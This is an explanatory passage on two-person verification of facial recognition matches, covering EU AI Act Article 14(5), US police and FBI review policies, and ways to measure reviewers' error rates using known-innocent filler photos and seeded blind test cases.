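The best-known legal requirement for a second reviewer is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a shop's footage. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

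The word "separately" suggests that each person must make a comparison, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The Act's introductory notes allow one of the two to be the system's operator, and suggest that an automatic log of both checks could be enough. An operator could therefore find a match and ask a colleague to confirm it, which is much like the FBI's procedure in the Mayfield case.

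The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it, along with other requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027.

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for people who compare faces professionally, recommends the four steps that fingerprint examiners use: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. Verification under this method may or may not be blind. FBI examiners used the same method when they misidentified Mayfield.

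American police policies often require peer review of a possible match before it goes to a detective:

| Rule or policy | Who checks the match | Must the second person be blind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two qualified people | Not specified |
| Working group's four-step method | A second examiner | The method leaves this open |
| Detroit police, at the time of Porcha Woodruff's arrest | Another examiner and a supervisor | Not required |
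| New York police | Other investigators in the same unit, then a supervisor | Not required |
| FBI, conclusions about a single fingerprint | An examiner from another team | Yes |

Detroit followed its policy in the Woodruff case, since two colleagues approved the investigator's choice. But they knew which candidate the investigator had chosen, so their approval was much weaker evidence than two blind selections from the full list of 73 candidates would have been. The approval in the Williams case took four minutes, which was long enough to look at two photos but not to work through the 486 candidates.

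Blind review of every search would roughly double the reviewers' work. A force could save time by having a second person review only the searches that produced a lead, but that person would know that the first reviewer had picked someone from every list. Adding some lists from which the first reviewer picked nobody would solve this problem, much as the FBI includes exclusions and inconclusive results. Checking those extra lists could also reveal offenders the first reviewer missed.

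### Measuring errors with known-innocent photos and test cases

A unit cannot tell from agreement alone whether its reviewers are accurate or make the same mistakes, so it needs some cases with known answers. In 2013, Gary Wells and two colleagues proposed adding fillers, like those in a police lineup, to forensic comparisons. For a face search, a unit could add photos of people who resemble the probe but were in prison on the day of the crime.

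Choosing a filler is an obvious mistake, and it harms nobody because police know that the person is innocent. A unit can also use fillers to estimate how often reviewers pick other wrong candidates. Suppose it adds two fillers to each of 1,000 lists of eight candidates, and reviewers pick somebody from 500 lists, including a filler from 50. That is about 25 picks for each of the two filler places. If the wrong candidates from the search are equally convincing, reviewers should have picked them about 175 to 200 times, depending on how many lists include the offender. So of the 450 picks that were not fillers, about 250 to 275, or 56% to 61%, were probably right.

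This estimate does not require police to discover the truth in any case, but it depends heavily on the quality of the fillers. If fillers are only half as convincing as the other wrong candidates, 350 to 400 of the 450 choices were wrong, and only 11% to 22% were right. Good fillers are hard to find because the people who were in prison on a given day are a much smaller gallery than the one police searched, and smaller galleries produce weaker lookalikes. The method is therefore better at detecting a careless unit than at proving that a unit is accurate.

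Fillers also make lists longer and may distract reviewers from the right person. Seeded test cases, which are searches with known answers mixed into normal work, avoid this because they leave real searches unchanged. Laboratories in other fields already use them. Houston's forensic laboratory put 376 fingerprints into 144 blind test cases over two years, according to CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics. Researchers also used software to grade each print's quality from 0 to 100 so that they could relate examiners' performance to image quality. A facial recognition unit would need to break down its reviewers' results in a similar way.

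Small blind-testing programmes can miss high error rates. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues describe how Dutch police submitted 21 made-up firearms cases to the national forensic laboratory as real ones in 2015 and 2016. Examiners reached 53 conclusions, 31 of them about cartridge cases that came from the same gun, which left at most 22 chances to make a false match. Even if examiners made none, their underlying false-match rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%.

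Face searches are easier to seed with test cases because the evidence is just a digital image. A unit could give the same target-absent lists to two blind reviewers and count how often both chose the same wrong person. The unit would then measure their shared errors directly, rather than assume that two reviewers who are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong only 9% of the time. With 200 lists, the unit could not reliably distinguish a shared error rate of 9% from one of 13%, but with 1,000 it could.
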